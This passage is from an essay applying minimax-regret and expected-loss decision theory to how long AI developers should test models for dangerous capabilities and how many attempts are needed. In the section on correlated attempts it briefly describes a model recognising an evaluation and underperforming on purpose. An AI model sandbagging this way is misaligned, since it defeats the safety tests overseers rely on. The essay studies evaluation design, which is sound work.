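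It would have to explain why it withheld one model in twenty because of a random number, and its largest regret would fall by only about 0.6.

### How far to trust a prior

The choice between expected loss and minimax regret depends largely on where the prior came from. Manski accepts that expected loss may be compelling for someone with a credible prior, but adds that Bayesians have long struggled to explain how to get one. He quotes James Berger, a leading Bayesian statistician, who warned that a Bayesian analysis with an inappropriate prior can satisfy the axioms of rationality and still be "terrible in a practical sense".

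Epanomeritakis and Viviano took 42 evaluations of programmes that give cash to poor households and used two methods to assess which programmes most deserved a follow-up study. One was empirical Bayes, which estimates a prior from all the studies and then applies it to each. The other was minimax regret, under which they ranked programmes by the highest price worth paying for a second study as precise as the original.

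The methods disagreed most about a programme in Nepal. Its estimated effect on monthly consumption was −3.9 per $100 transferred, with a standard error of 37, so the study provided almost no information about the programme's effect. Empirical Bayes gave 99.7% of the weight to the prior, which implied that the programme probably worked about as well as the others. A second study of the same quality would hardly have changed that estimate, so the programme ranked near the bottom for follow-up under empirical Bayes, but first under minimax regret. Similarly, if a tester puts the chance of a dangerous capability at 0.1%, that confident prior makes more evidence look worthless.

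The Bayesian answer may still be right about Nepal. If the programme resembles the other 41, their results are good evidence about it, and another very noisy study would waste money. The disagreement is about whether it does resemble them. Developers face the same question when they use a series of harmless older models to predict what a new model can do.

Epanomeritakis and Viviano also ran simulations based on the 42 programmes. When they included administrative costs, choosing follow-ups by minimax regret produced more welfare than the alternatives, including empirical Bayes. This is weaker evidence for minimax regret than it seems, because the simulations treated each programme's original estimate as its true effect. Some of the most extreme "true" effects therefore came from the noisiest studies, which put empirical Bayes at a disadvantage because it discounts noisy estimates.

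Both the shape and the average of a prior can affect when to stop testing. Adusumilli compares the minimax-regret stopping rule with the rule other economists derived from bell-shaped priors, and finds that they differ qualitatively as well as in how much testing they recommend. Two testers could therefore agree on the most likely size of an effect and still stop at very different times.

Minimax regret has the opposite weakness, because its worst case may be one that nobody believes. Opocher notes that the states producing the largest regret are often artificial and implausible, a common criticism of the approach. In the developer's problem, however, the worst state is that the capability is present, which is a serious possibility for a frontier model. One remedy Opocher suggests is to recalculate the worst case after seeing some data, using only the states that the data haven't ruled out.

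None of the criteria protects against a possibility the developer hasn't listed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes decision theory as the study of "known unknowns", where the decision-maker can at least list the possible states. The two-state model leaves out a capability that the testers' methods can't reach, so it would falsely reassure a developer using either expected loss or minimax regret.

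### Compromises between a prior and the worst case

A developer that only partly trusts its prior can compromise between 3.2 weeks and 12.4. In 1952 the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed minimising the average loss under the prior while keeping the worst-case loss below a fixed limit. *A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes* (Koenker and Gu, 2026) applies the idea to estimating many unknown quantities from noisy measurements. In one of its examples, the modified rule limits the worst-case error to about 1.67, whereas the ordinary Bayesian rule's worst-case error is unbounded.

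Suppose the developer's prior is 1% and it won't accept a largest regret above 50, the most it could regret if it restricted the model at once. The shortest test that meets this limit lasts 6.3 weeks. Compared with the 3.2-week test, it raises average regret under the 1% prior from 5.2 to 6.7 and lowers the largest regret from 203 to 50.

Hodges and Lehmann also showed that setting such a limit is equivalent to mixing the prior with a worst-case prior. Here the developer acts as if there were a 3.6% chance that its 1% estimate was worthless and the capability was certainly present. This raises its effective prior to about 4.6%, and the formula for expected loss then gives the same 6.3 weeks. Some developers may find it easier to discuss how likely their estimate is to be worthless than to choose a limit on regret.

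Epanomeritakis and Viviano propose a different compromise, in which the researcher chooses how much weight to give the prior, from 0 (minimax regret) to 1 (minimising expected loss). They prove that, compared with relying fully on the prior, a weight of one half achieves at least half of the improvement in average regret and causes at most half of the increase in the largest regret. For other weights, the bounds change in proportion to the weight.

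Their theorem assumes normally distributed estimates and a prior symmetric around zero, so it doesn't cover the developer's problem. A similar guarantee holds there because the average regret and the largest regret are both convex in testing time, so each additional week lowers them by less than the one before or raises them by more. If a test's length is a weighted average of 3.2 and 12.4 weeks, its average regret is therefore no higher than the same weighted average of the two plans' average regrets, and likewise for its largest regret.

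With equal weights, the test lasts 7.8 weeks. Its average regret under the 1% prior is 8.0, and its largest regret is 27.8. Compared with a 12.4-week test, it achieves 61% of the reduction in average regret that a 3.2-week test would, with only 7% of the increase in largest regret. This is much better than the guaranteed trade-off because the first few weeks of testing beyond 3.2 remove most of the danger, leaving very little for the last few weeks before 12.4 to remove.

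A developer might also be unable to settle on one prior but able to agree on a range. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) studies how to minimise the highest average regret over a set of priors. For a developer choosing how long to test, average regret rises with the prior chance of danger, so only the top of the range affects the answer. If everyone accepts that the chance of danger is between 1% and 10%, the developer should test for 7.8 weeks, and the answer would be the same if the range started at 0.01%. For the two testers whose priors were 5% and 50%, the answer is 11 weeks.

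This makes the argument about priors easier, because the developer has to defend only a ceiling. A ceiling of 10% shortens testing by 4.6 weeks compared with minimax regret, and a ceiling of 50% shortens it by 1.4 weeks. If the developer can't defend any ceiling, the recommendation returns to 12.4 weeks.

The developer should commit to its plan before testing begins, whichever compromise it adopts. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* finds that with a set of priors, the best plan before seeing the data generally differs from the choice that looks best afterwards. A developer free to recalculate could end up following neither.

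## How many test attempts do the treatment-choice results call for?

The recommendation to test for 12.4 weeks assumes that a capability is either present or absent, and that a single success proves it is present. Real capabilities often vary in degree. An AI model might write a working exploit in 3 of 200 attempts, and the developer then has to decide whether that rate is too high. Effort here means the number of attempts. The closest published results come from research on clinical trials, where the equivalent question is how many patients to enrol.

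### Choosing a treatment from trial data

*Statistical treatment rules for heterogeneous populations* (Manski, 2004) applied minimax regret to a planner who must use data from a randomised trial to choose a treatment for a population. The simplest way to use the data is the empirical success rule, which gives everyone the treatment that did better in the trial, however small its lead.

In a given state, the regret of a rule is the gap between the two treatments' average outcomes multiplied by the chance that the planner chooses the worse treatment. Suppose treatment A cures 60% of patients and treatment B cures 50%, and the trial is so small that B comes out ahead one time in five, in which case the planner chooses it. The regret is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or an average of two lost cures per hundred patients.

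Regret is largest when the gap between the treatments is moderate. A trial will nearly always reveal a large gap, and choosing the wrong treatment does little harm if the gap is tiny.

Stoye (2009) derived exact minimax-regret rules in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*. If outcomes are either success or failure and both groups are the same size, the rule is the empirical success rule, with a coin toss to settle ties. If the groups are unequal, the rule can be quite different. In the formula Opocher gives, the planner subtracts half of each group's size from its number of successes and picks the treatment with the higher score. Suppose one patient tried a new drug and recovered, while eight out of ten recovered on the old one. The new drug has the better success rate, but it scores 0.5 and the old drug scores 3, so the planner keeps the old drug.

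### When is a sample large enough?

Manski and Tetenov look for a trial large enough to allow an ε-optimal rule, one whose regret never exceeds ε. To find a sufficient size, they use Hoeffding's 1963 inequality, which limits how often a sample average is far from the true average when outcomes have a known range.

Suppose each treatment has n patients and the better treatment is better by an average of Δ. According to Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the worse treatment does at least as well in the trial is no more than exp(−nΔ²/range²). The regret of the empirical success rule is therefore at most

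Δ · exp(−nΔ²/range²).

This expression is largest when Δ = range/√(2n), where it equals range/√(2en). (In this formula e is Euler's number, about 2.718, and not testing effort.) The largest regret is therefore no more than ε if

n ≥ (1/2e)(range/ε)².

An outcome such as survival, which counts as 1 or 0, has a range of 1. A tolerance of 0.01, or one percentage point of survival, then requires 1,840 patients per treatment.

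The bound holds for any distribution of outcomes within the range, which makes it very cautious. With 1,840 patients per treatment, the worst-case gap between the treatments is about 1.6 percentage points, and at that gap the inequality caps the chance of a wrong choice at 61%. If both treatments succeed about half the time, the actual chance is about 16%.

For two treatments with success-or-failure outcomes, Manski and Tetenov calculated the largest regret exactly and found that 145 patients per treatment are enough to keep it within a tolerance of 0.01. They did the same for planners who adopt a new treatment only if it passes a conventional one-sided significance test.

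| Tolerance ε | Empirical success rule | General bound | 5% significance test | 1% significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 145 | 1,840 | 3,488 | 7,963 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 74 | 138 | 310 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 9 | 16 | 35 |

The bottom row's figure of one patient per treatment is easy to check. If a coin toss settles ties, the chance of choosing the wrong treatment is (1 − Δ)/2, so the regret is Δ(1 − Δ)/2. This is never more than 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points. A tolerance of 15 percentage points therefore requires very little data, though I don't recommend two-patient trials on this basis.

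### Why significance tests need more patients

A conventional trial starts from the hypothesis that the new treatment is no better than the standard one. Researchers limit the chance of wrongly adopting it to 5%. They then enrol enough patients that, if the new treatment is better by a stated amount, the chance of wrongly rejecting it is 10% or 20%. Manski objects that the theory of testing gives no reason for these percentages and ignores how serious each mistake would be.

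*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) illustrates the objection with a cancer whose patients live for one year on average under the standard treatment. A new treatment would give them either four months or five years. With a 5% chance of choosing the new treatment if it is worse and a 20% chance of rejecting it if it is better, the regret is 0.4 months in the first case and 9.6 months in the second. Swapping the two error rates would change these figures to 1.6 and 2.4 months, cutting the largest regret by three quarters.

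The same asymmetry explains the 3,488 patients in the table. A planner who requires significance at the 5% level will often turn down a treatment that is only slightly better. Even with that many patients, the planner has about a 58% chance of turning down a treatment that is better by 1.7 percentage points, according to a normal approximation.

A trial's power, its chance of detecting the stated difference, doesn't indicate its largest regret either. In Manski and Tetenov's example, a trial with 309 patients per treatment has 80% power to detect a difference of ten points. Its regret is about 0.02 if the difference is ten points, but reaches 0.034 at smaller differences. A planner using the empirical success rule could keep the largest regret below 0.03 with 17 patients per treatment.

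Manski and Tetenov's *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment* (2019) applies the idea to a real trial that compared surgery to remove melanoma patients' lymph nodes with monitoring the nodes by ultrasound. The investigators assigned 971 patients to surgery and 968 to monitoring to have an 83% chance of detecting a five-point difference in three-year survival from melanoma. They were therefore willing to accept a 17% chance of missing a difference of that size, which is a regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085.

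Manski and Tetenov took that figure as their tolerance. They also counted lymphedema, a chronic swelling that surgery can cause, as a loss worth one fifth of a patient's survival. They concluded that 244 patients per treatment would have been enough. A normal approximation gives the same number, or 200 if lymphedema is left out. Including lymphedema raises the number because it widens the range of possible outcomes after surgery.

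The sample can be much smaller, but only if doctors also use the data differently. They would have to act on whichever treatment came out ahead, even by a margin that most medical journals would call insignificant.

### From patients to attempts

These theorems are about patients, and applying them to elicitation is new. Suppose that attempts at a task are independent and that the model succeeds in a proportion p of them. Let p₀ be the tolerable rate, at which releasing the model and restricting it are equally good. Manski describes clinical decisions of the same form, in which aggressive treatment is best if the probability of illness is above a known threshold. He points out that the clinician only needs to know which side of the threshold the probability is on.

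The equivalent of the empirical success rule is to release the model if its observed success rate is below p₀ and restrict it otherwise. If the true rate differs from p₀ by Δ, then a wrong decision costs Δ, measured on the scale of the success rate. With n attempts, the observed rate is roughly normal with a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single attempt. The regret is therefore

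Δ · Φ(−Δ√n/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Writing h for Δ√n/σ turns this into (σ/√n) · hΦ(−h). The product hΦ(−h) reaches its maximum of about 0.17 when h is about 0.75, so the largest regret is about 0.17σ/√n.

A tolerance of ε then requires (0.17σ/ε)² attempts. With σ at its maximum of 0.5 and ε at 0.01, this comes to 73 attempts. That is about half of the trial's 145 patients per treatment, because the developer has to estimate only one rate. The developer already knows the loss from restriction, as doctors would know the results of a standard treatment.

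Seventy-three attempts are enough to meet a tolerance of 0.01, but that tolerance permits some large mistakes. In the worst case, the model's success rate is 4.4 percentage points above the tolerable rate, and the developer releases the model 23% of the time.

The figure also applies only to tolerable rates near 50%, where σ is close to 0.5. For a dangerous capability, the tolerable rate is probably much lower. If it is 1%, a developer who restricts the model without testing it has a regret of at most 0.01, which occurs when the model never succeeds. A regret tolerance of 0.01 would therefore require no attempts. The tolerance has to be well below the tolerable rate to be useful.

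With a tolerance of 0.001 and a tolerable rate of 1%, the formula gives about 286 attempts. The normal approximation is doubtful with so few expected successes, but a Poisson calculation, which suits rare events, gives the same answer. The developer would release the model if at most two of the 286 attempts succeeded.

In the running example, regret and the loss from testing are both measured in weeks. Suppose the harm from releasing a model is proportional to its success rate, reaching 1050 weeks for a model that always succeeds. Restricting the model still loses 50 weeks, so the tolerable success rate is 50/1050, or 4.8%. The largest regret after n attempts is then about 38/√n weeks. Reducing it to one week would take about 1,450 attempts, not counting the loss from the testing itself.

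### How many failures in a row?

AI researchers have mostly used significance tests to study rare capabilities. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, the chance that n attempts all fail is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 299 attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure for harmful responses to test prompts. The number of attempts needed is inversely proportional to the success rate, so ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 at the same 5% threshold would take about 300,000 failures in a row.

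*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML, 2026) sets out the statistics for claiming that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Evaluators choose a threshold and test whether the model's true success rate is below it. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this standard to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones had too little statistical power to support their claims at the thresholds their policies implied.

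They also adjust for testing several capabilities at once, since each extra test is another chance of a false all-clear. The simplest adjustment divides the 5% equally among the capabilities, so an evaluator checking ten of them against a 1% threshold would need 528 failures in a row for each.

The 299 attempts from the significance test and the 286 from minimax regret are close only because the tolerance happened to be 0.001. The two rules lead to different decisions. Under the 299-attempt rule, the developer restricts the model after a single success. A model with a true rate of 0.36%, about a third of the tolerable 1%, would succeed at least once and be restricted about 66% of the time. Under this rule, the largest regret from wrongly restricting a model is about 0.0042, compared with about 0.00006 from wrongly releasing one. The developer is in effect treating regret from a wrong release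 as about 70 times worse than regret from a wrong restriction.

Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, studied weights of this kind. The planner multiplies the maximum regret from wrongly adopting a new treatment by a chosen weight, then minimises the larger of that and the maximum regret from wrongly rejecting the treatment. Opocher reports that a 5% significance test corresponds to a weight of about 102, and a 1% test to about 970. METR's example protocol, which requires a 95% confidence interval to lie below the danger threshold, also implies a heavy weight.

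Such a weight can count the same harm twice, even for a model that could help build a biological weapon, because the tolerable rate of 4.8% in the running example already reflects the harm from a release. Adding a weight of 102 would make one week lost through a wrong release count as much as 102 weeks lost through a wrong restriction. It would also make testing much longer. With σ at 0.5, a developer using a 5% test would need about 1,750 attempts instead of 73 to keep both unweighted regrets below 0.01.

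An asymmetric standard has a better justification when one party runs the tests and another makes the decision. Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical hypothesis testing and private information*, considers people who propose an innovation and must pay for its trial. They gain from approval even if the innovation is harmful, and they know more about its quality than the regulator does. If harmful innovations rarely pass, people who know theirs is harmful have little reason to pay for a trial. Manski and Tetenov likewise limit the analysis in their melanoma paper to trials that help doctors choose between existing treatments, and say that drug approval may require attention to companies' incentives.

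A developer testing its own model is much like a drug company seeking approval, so a regulator could reasonably demand more attempts and a stricter cutoff than a well-intentioned developer would need for its own decision.

### What happens when the harm is severe

In the model with weeks of testing, a tenfold increase in L adds only 4.6 weeks. The required number of attempts rises much more steeply with harm. If a model that always succeeds did ten times as much harm as in the running example, the tolerable rate would fall to about 0.5%, and keeping the largest regret to one week would take about 15,000 attempts instead of 1,450.

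The difference lies in the worst case. When a capability is simply present or absent, testing finds it at the same rate λ however much harm it could do. When the capability comes in degrees, the worst case is a model whose rate is just above the tolerable one. As the potential harm grows, the tolerable rate falls, and it takes more attempts to tell rates just above it from rates just below it.

The choice between the two models depends on the threat. Success rates matter for crimes like phishing, where a criminal makes thousands of attempts and the damage grows with the number that work. With a pathogen design, one success may be enough to do the damage, and a criminal can keep trying until an attempt works. The model with weeks of testing seems to fit that case better, because what matters is whether the capability can be elicited at all.

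Average regret is also a less comfortable guide when harm could be severe. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, propose averaging the square of the regret, which penalises rules that usually do well but occasionally fail badly. The resulting rules are fractional, meaning they give the treatment to only part of the population. Under the formula Opocher reports for normally distributed estimates, a planner would treat 92% of people if the estimate favoured the treatment by one standard error, and half if the estimate was neutral.

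A developer could imitate this by releasing a model to only some users. But withholding a drug from 8% of patients protects those patients, whereas an attacker needs only one account to misuse a model. Unless the developer can choose its users carefully, releasing the model to 92% of them may be almost as risky as releasing it to everyone.

### When attempts resemble one another

The formulas assume that attempts are independent, but repeated attempts at a task rarely are. Suppose testers make 300 attempts using ten prompts, 30 times each, and the results of any two attempts with the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 attempts are then about as informative as 19 independent ones, by a standard formula for clustered samples. The testers would learn more from trying new prompts than from repeating the same ones.

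Kaur shows how much the elicitation method can matter. Suppose a method would succeed 90% of the time on a dangerous model and 10% of the time on an acceptable one. One failed attempt with this method is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 failed attempts with a set of prompts meant to distinguish a 0.1% rate of harmful responses from a 0.05% rate. These rates are illustrative, but they suggest that testers with a limited budget should usually improve their methods before paying for more attempts. A method that succeeds equally often on both kinds of model provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

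The problem is more serious if a model recognises a test and underperforms on purpose. Its attempts may all fail because of the same decision, in which case failures after the first add almost no information. Similarly, when a trial can't recruit part of the population, Manski and Tetenov's bound on regret includes a term that enrolling more patients can't reduce.

Testers also have to decide which tasks to try. Stoye proved that if nothing is known about how results in different groups of patients are related, minimax regret can be applied to each group separately. By analogy, a developer that assumed nothing about how exploiting web browsers relates to exploiting databases would need a full set of attempts for each. Twenty kinds of task at 73 attempts each would require 1,460 attempts. As the number of kinds grows, most will have no attempts, and the rule's choices will eventually stop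 depending on the data.

Most testers would find that absurd, because a model's skill at one kind of task is usually some guide to its skill at another. According to Opocher, Stoye later showed that if groups can differ by only a limited amount, a minimax-regret planner may combine their results. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) study when testing an AI model in some environments can support a guarantee about all of them. They find that the number of tests required depends on a statistical measure of how far the environments differ. A developer therefore needs a defensible limit on how much success rates vary between tasks, which more attempts at the same task won't provide.

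### What the tolerance leaves out

Manski and Tetenov leave out the cost of the trial, so the formula gives 73 attempts whether each one takes a cent of computing or a week of an expert's time. Cutting the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the number a hundredfold, to about 7,200, and the formula doesn't show whether the improvement is worth the money.

Including the cost of each attempt in the regret would determine how many attempts to run, as it did for weeks of testing. Epanomeritakis and Viviano do the same for follow-up studies, even when the two kinds of error have different weights.

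## When is the recommended effort finite, and when does the rule give no answer?

When the cost of testing counts as regret, minimax regret also limits how much a developer should test, because it never recommends spending more on tests than the maximum regret from skipping them. But under some assumptions it recommends no testing, and under others it doesn't distinguish between one week of testing and a hundred.

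### A cap on spending

The cap is a new, unpublished result, but its proof is short. For any plan for testing a model and then deciding what to do with it, the regret in each state of the world is the average cost of the tests plus the average amount by which the final decision falls short of the best one. This shortfall can't be negative, so the plan's regret in each state is at least its average testing cost in that state.

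Suppose some option without testing has a largest regret of R. A plan that minimises the largest regret must then have a largest regret of at most R, so its average spending on tests can't exceed R in any state.

In the running example, restricting the model at once has a largest regret of 50, so minimax regret never recommends tests that take more than 50 weeks on average. If the developer is willing to choose randomly between releasing and restricting, the cap falls to 47.6 weeks. The proof doesn't use λ, L or the shape of the detection curve, so a developer can rely on the cap even if it knows nothing about how quickly its testers find capabilities.

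The cap applies to average spending, so a plan that chooses the test length at random could include a small chance of a very long test. If the plan sets a fixed maximum length instead, that length can't exceed 50 weeks, because when the capability is absent, the testers never find it and the test runs to the end.

In a related result, Epanomeritakis and Viviano prove that, under minimax regret, a follow-up study is worth paying for only if it costs less than a break-even amount, which depends on the first study's estimate and the precision of both studies. For an illustrative $10 million cash-transfer programme, the median break-even amount across their 42 evaluations was about $3,500, while the mean was $310,000. Most of the evaluations were already conclusive enough to act on, but a few noisy ones would have justified an expensive follow-up.

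Their result assumes that the second study costs the same whatever the policy's effect, which leaves out the benefits that people forgo while they wait. This would be a poor assumption for an AI model, because people lose more from a month's delay if the model is harmless. The cap doesn't depend on this assumption, since it limits spending in each state separately. It does assume that testing has no value beyond informing the decision. If testing also helps the developer design better safeguards, the cap applies to the cost of testing minus that benefit.

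### Losses without a ceiling

The cap requires only one option with a finite largest regret. Suppose a developer sets no upper limit on L, because it can't rule out a pandemic that ends civilisation, but accepts that restricting a harmless model loses at most 50. Any test that could miss the capability then has an unlimited largest regret, so the developer restricts the model at once.

Suppose instead that L is 1000 and the developer puts no ceiling on B, perhaps because the model might help cure several diseases. The largest regret from restricting immediately is then unlimited. The best fixed-length test still lasts 12.4 weeks, because B doesn't appear in the formula for its length.

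If neither loss has a ceiling, the largest regret is unlimited for every plan, whether the plan calls for a day of testing or a decade. All plans tie, so the criterion gives no answer.

The recommended effort is finite even with unlimited losses, as long as larger losses are easier to detect. In a clinical trial, for example, the worst case is a moderate difference between treatments, however large a difference the planner considers possible. Epanomeritakis and Viviano prove that their rule is therefore the same for any ceiling on the policy's effect above 0.76 standard errors. Adusumilli puts no ceiling on the difference between treatments and still obtains a finite threshold for stopping.

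The model with weeks of testing lacks this protection, because a capability that would do a thousand times more harm is no easier to elicit. The largest regret is finite only if the harm multiplied by the chance of missing the capability stays within some limit.

### Tests that cost nothing

If c is zero, no finite amount of testing is best, just as when regret leaves out the cost of testing. The same is true of attempts. *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that with normally distributed outcomes and known noise, the largest regret over all possible treatment effects is proportional to 1/√n for a trial with n participants. If participants cost nothing, adding more is therefore always better. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the total number of participants and asking how to divide them among groups.

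Even a very small cost of testing makes the recommended effort finite. If a week of testing cost a thousandth of what it does in the running example, the best test would last 26.2 weeks instead of 12.4. A large developer running automated attempts overnight may spend almost nothing on computing, but delaying a release is still costly.

### Detection rates without a floor

Suppose the testers can't rule out any positive value of λ, the rate at which they would find the capability, however small. However long they test, the chance of a miss is almost 1 if λ is close enough to zero. The largest regret from testing for e weeks is then ce + L, which is lowest when e is zero. The developer therefore doesn't test, and restricts the model at once because 50 is less than 1000.

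In this case the criterion does give an answer, but most testers wouldn't like it. The developer would ignore even a free test, because no test of finite length could lower its largest regret. An ordinary capability test is then an example of the ignored experiments that Parmigiani described.

A floor under λ makes testing worthwhile again. The developer only needs a rate that it is confident the testers would at least match, not the true rate. Regret is largest at the floor, so the developer uses the floor in the formula for e*. The table shows the result for c = 1, L = 1000 and B = 50.

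| Lowest detection rate considered possible | Best test if the developer tests | Largest regret of that test | Minimax-regret choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per week | 12.4 weeks | 14.4 | Test |
| 0.25 | 22.1 weeks | 26.1 | Test |
| 0.15 | 33.4 weeks | 40.1 | Test |
| 0.115 | 41.3 weeks | 50.0 | Tie |
| 0.05 | 78.2 weeks | 98.2 | Restrict at once |

As confidence in the testers falls, the rule first recommends a longer test and then no test at all. The switch happens at a discovery rate of about 0.115 per week, at which the testers would need six weeks to have an even chance of finding a capability that is present. A developer that can't vouch for at least that rate should restrict the model.

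It is hard to vouch for a floor because the rate depends on who does the testing and how. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the makeup of a red team (a group that searches for a model's vulnerabilities and potential for misuse), its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can all significantly affect what the team finds.

Kaur proves a similar limit for attempts. Suppose testers want to distinguish a model with an elevated rate of harmful responses from one with half that rate, and they can make at most 100,000 independent attempts. If the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, then even if no attempt produces a harmful response, the results can't double the odds that the model is the safer one, and only a more sensitive method would help.

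Kaur recommends measuring sensitivity with a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their procedure succeeds on them. The measured rate may be too high for the model under test if that model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation. A single control gives one value of λ, but the developer needs a value that holds for the hardest capability it is worried about.

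The developer could do without a floor if capabilities that were harder to find were also less harmful. *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) gives a theorem for this situation in software. Under fairly common assumptions, a program that began with N faults has an average failure rate of at most N/(2.718t) after a time t in use. Frequent faults show up early and engineers fix them, while a fault rare enough to survive for long seldom causes a failure.

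The same algebra, applied to the developer's problem, gives a finite answer with no floor. Suppose L is proportional to λ and equals 1000 when λ is 0.5. After e weeks of testing, the expected harm from a miss is then at most about 736/e, whatever λ is. The best test lasts 27 weeks and has a largest regret of 54, so restricting at once is only slightly better.

That would be a reasonable model of accidents, in which the same rare inputs cause failures before and after release. It doesn't suit misuse, because a pathogen design is just as deadly whether it takes an afternoon or a year to elicit.

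### The tail of the detection curve

The recommendation to test for 12.4 weeks depends on the chance of a miss falling exponentially. If the chance after e weeks is instead 1/(1 + e/2), detection starts at the same rate of 0.5 per week, but later weeks of testing remove a much smaller share of the remaining chance of a miss.

| Weeks of testing | Chance of a miss, constant rate | Chance of a miss, slow tail |
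|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 67% |
| 4 | 14% | 33% |
| 12.4 | 0.2% | 14% |
| 42.7 | Less than one in a billion | 4.5% |

With the slow tail, the regret when the capability is present is e + 1000/(1 + e/2). Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 + e/2)² = 500, so the best test lasts 42.7 weeks. Its largest regret is about 87, with 42.7 from testing and 44.7 from expected harm. Restricting at once has a largest regret of 50, so it is the better choice. A developer that wrongly assumed a constant rate and tested for 12.4 weeks would have a largest regret of about 151 instead of the 14.4 it expected.

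The tail also determines how much L matters. Testing is better than restricting at once for any L up to 5.3×10^10 with a constant rate, but only for L below 338 with the slow tail. With the slow tail, the length of the best test also grows roughly with the square root of L instead of its logarithm, so multiplying L by ten more than triples the length.

A slow tail also makes minimax regret and expected loss differ more in the effort they recommend. A developer who minimizes expected loss with a prior of 5% would test for 8 weeks, with an average regret of 18, compared with 47.5 for restricting at once. A developer using minimax regret would not run that test, because its largest regret is 208.

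The slow curve follows from a constant-rate model if λ varies from one capability to another, with an exponential distribution and an average of 0.5. Testers find the easy capabilities quickly, so the ones they haven't found after three months are mostly hard, and further testing reveals them slowly.

Language models show the same pattern when they make repeated attempts at a set of problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that attackers tried to get models to answer. For each problem or request, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of these chances usually falls much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because a few problems or requests have extremely low success rates.

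Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that the average follows a power law only if the distribution of success rates has a particular shape near zero. If success rates are spread evenly from zero upwards, the average chance of failure after k attempts is eventually proportional to 1/k, like the curve in the table. Llama 3 8B was an exception to the power law. Attackers got through with every request within their budget of attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the fall in the average chance of failure.

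These results concern automated attempts, not weeks of skilled work, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The mechanism is general, though.

Early results reveal little about the tail. After one week the two curves in the table differ by six percentage points, and telling them apart reliably would take a record of about 500 past capabilities. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain how extrapolation can go wrong. The chance of failure may be the sum of a large term that shrinks quickly and a small term that shrinks slowly. A small sample reveals only the large term, but the small one determines the chance of failure after many attempts.

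The method gives better predictions by modelling the whole distribution of difficulty and spending most of the attempts on the hardest problems. It assumes that attempts are independent and have a fixed chance of success, so it doesn't apply to testers who learn from their failures.

Using an average curve requires some knowledge of how λ varies among capabilities, which is a kind of prior. A developer that rejected this prior would have to plan for the lowest λ it considered possible.

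### A trial that uses up the population

*How Much to Experiment?* (Kawato and Sakaguchi, 2026) found that minimax regret can also fail to give a useful answer in the more familiar test-and-roll setting. A planner with N people to treat first runs a trial on m of them, assigning half to each of two treatments, and then gives everyone else whichever treatment did better.

If one treatment is better by an amount τ, the planner's regret is

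mτ/2 + (N − m)·τ·P(wrong choice).

The first term is the loss to the half of the trial's participants who received the worse treatment. The second is the expected loss to everyone else. A larger trial makes a wrong choice less likely, but it exposes more people to the worse treatment and leaves fewer to benefit from what the planner learns.

Kawato and Sakaguchi prove that minimax regret can't determine m without limits on both τ and the noise in people's outcomes. If τ has no limit, the first term alone makes the largest regret infinite for every m. If τ has a limit but the noise doesn't, the trial may provide no information, and the planner's choice is then no better than a coin toss. The largest regret is N/2 times the limit on τ for every m, so it is the same for a trial of two people as for a trial of nearly everyone.

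Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2026), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, report another complete tie, this time for a planner who cares about a quantile of the outcomes, such as the median, instead of the average. When the numbers of treated and untreated people in the trial are fixed, every rule for choosing a treatment is optimal, including rules that ignore the data. A developer concerned with a bad-case outcome instead of average harm could face the same tie. Adusumilli finds that almost all of his results still hold for quantiles when samples are large, so the tie probably depends on allowing any distribution of outcomes in a small sample.

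If limits are set, the rule gives an answer again, but the answer depends heavily on the limits. Kawato and Sakaguchi calculated the best trial size when outcomes have standard deviations of 2 under one treatment and 4 under the other.

| Largest effect considered possible | N = 200 | N = 500 | N = 1,000 | N = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 180 | 534 |
| 3 | 30 | 56 | 86 | 244 |
| 10 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 106 |

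With 500 people, raising the limit from 1 to 10 cuts the trial from 100 people to 24. But in capability testing, a larger possible harm calls for a longer test, up to the point where the developer restricts at once. In a test-and-roll trial, larger effects are easier to detect and also make the trial itself more harmful, whereas each week of capability testing adds the same loss c however dangerous the model is.

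### Why one third is the most anyone should test

Because the minimax-regret answer depends heavily on the limits, Kawato and Sakaguchi instead ask which trial sizes nobody should choose. They prove that with two treatments and normally distributed estimates, a trial of N/3 has lower regret than any larger trial, for every nonzero effect and every level of noise. Every trial of N/3 or smaller is admissible, meaning that no other size has lower regret in every case.

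The one third comes from the hardest case, in which the effect is tiny compared with the noise. A trial of m people then improves the planner's chance of choosing correctly by an amount proportional to √m, and this benefits the N − m people outside the trial. The total benefit is therefore proportional to (N − m)√m, which is largest when m is N/3. If the effect is easier to detect, the best trial is smaller.

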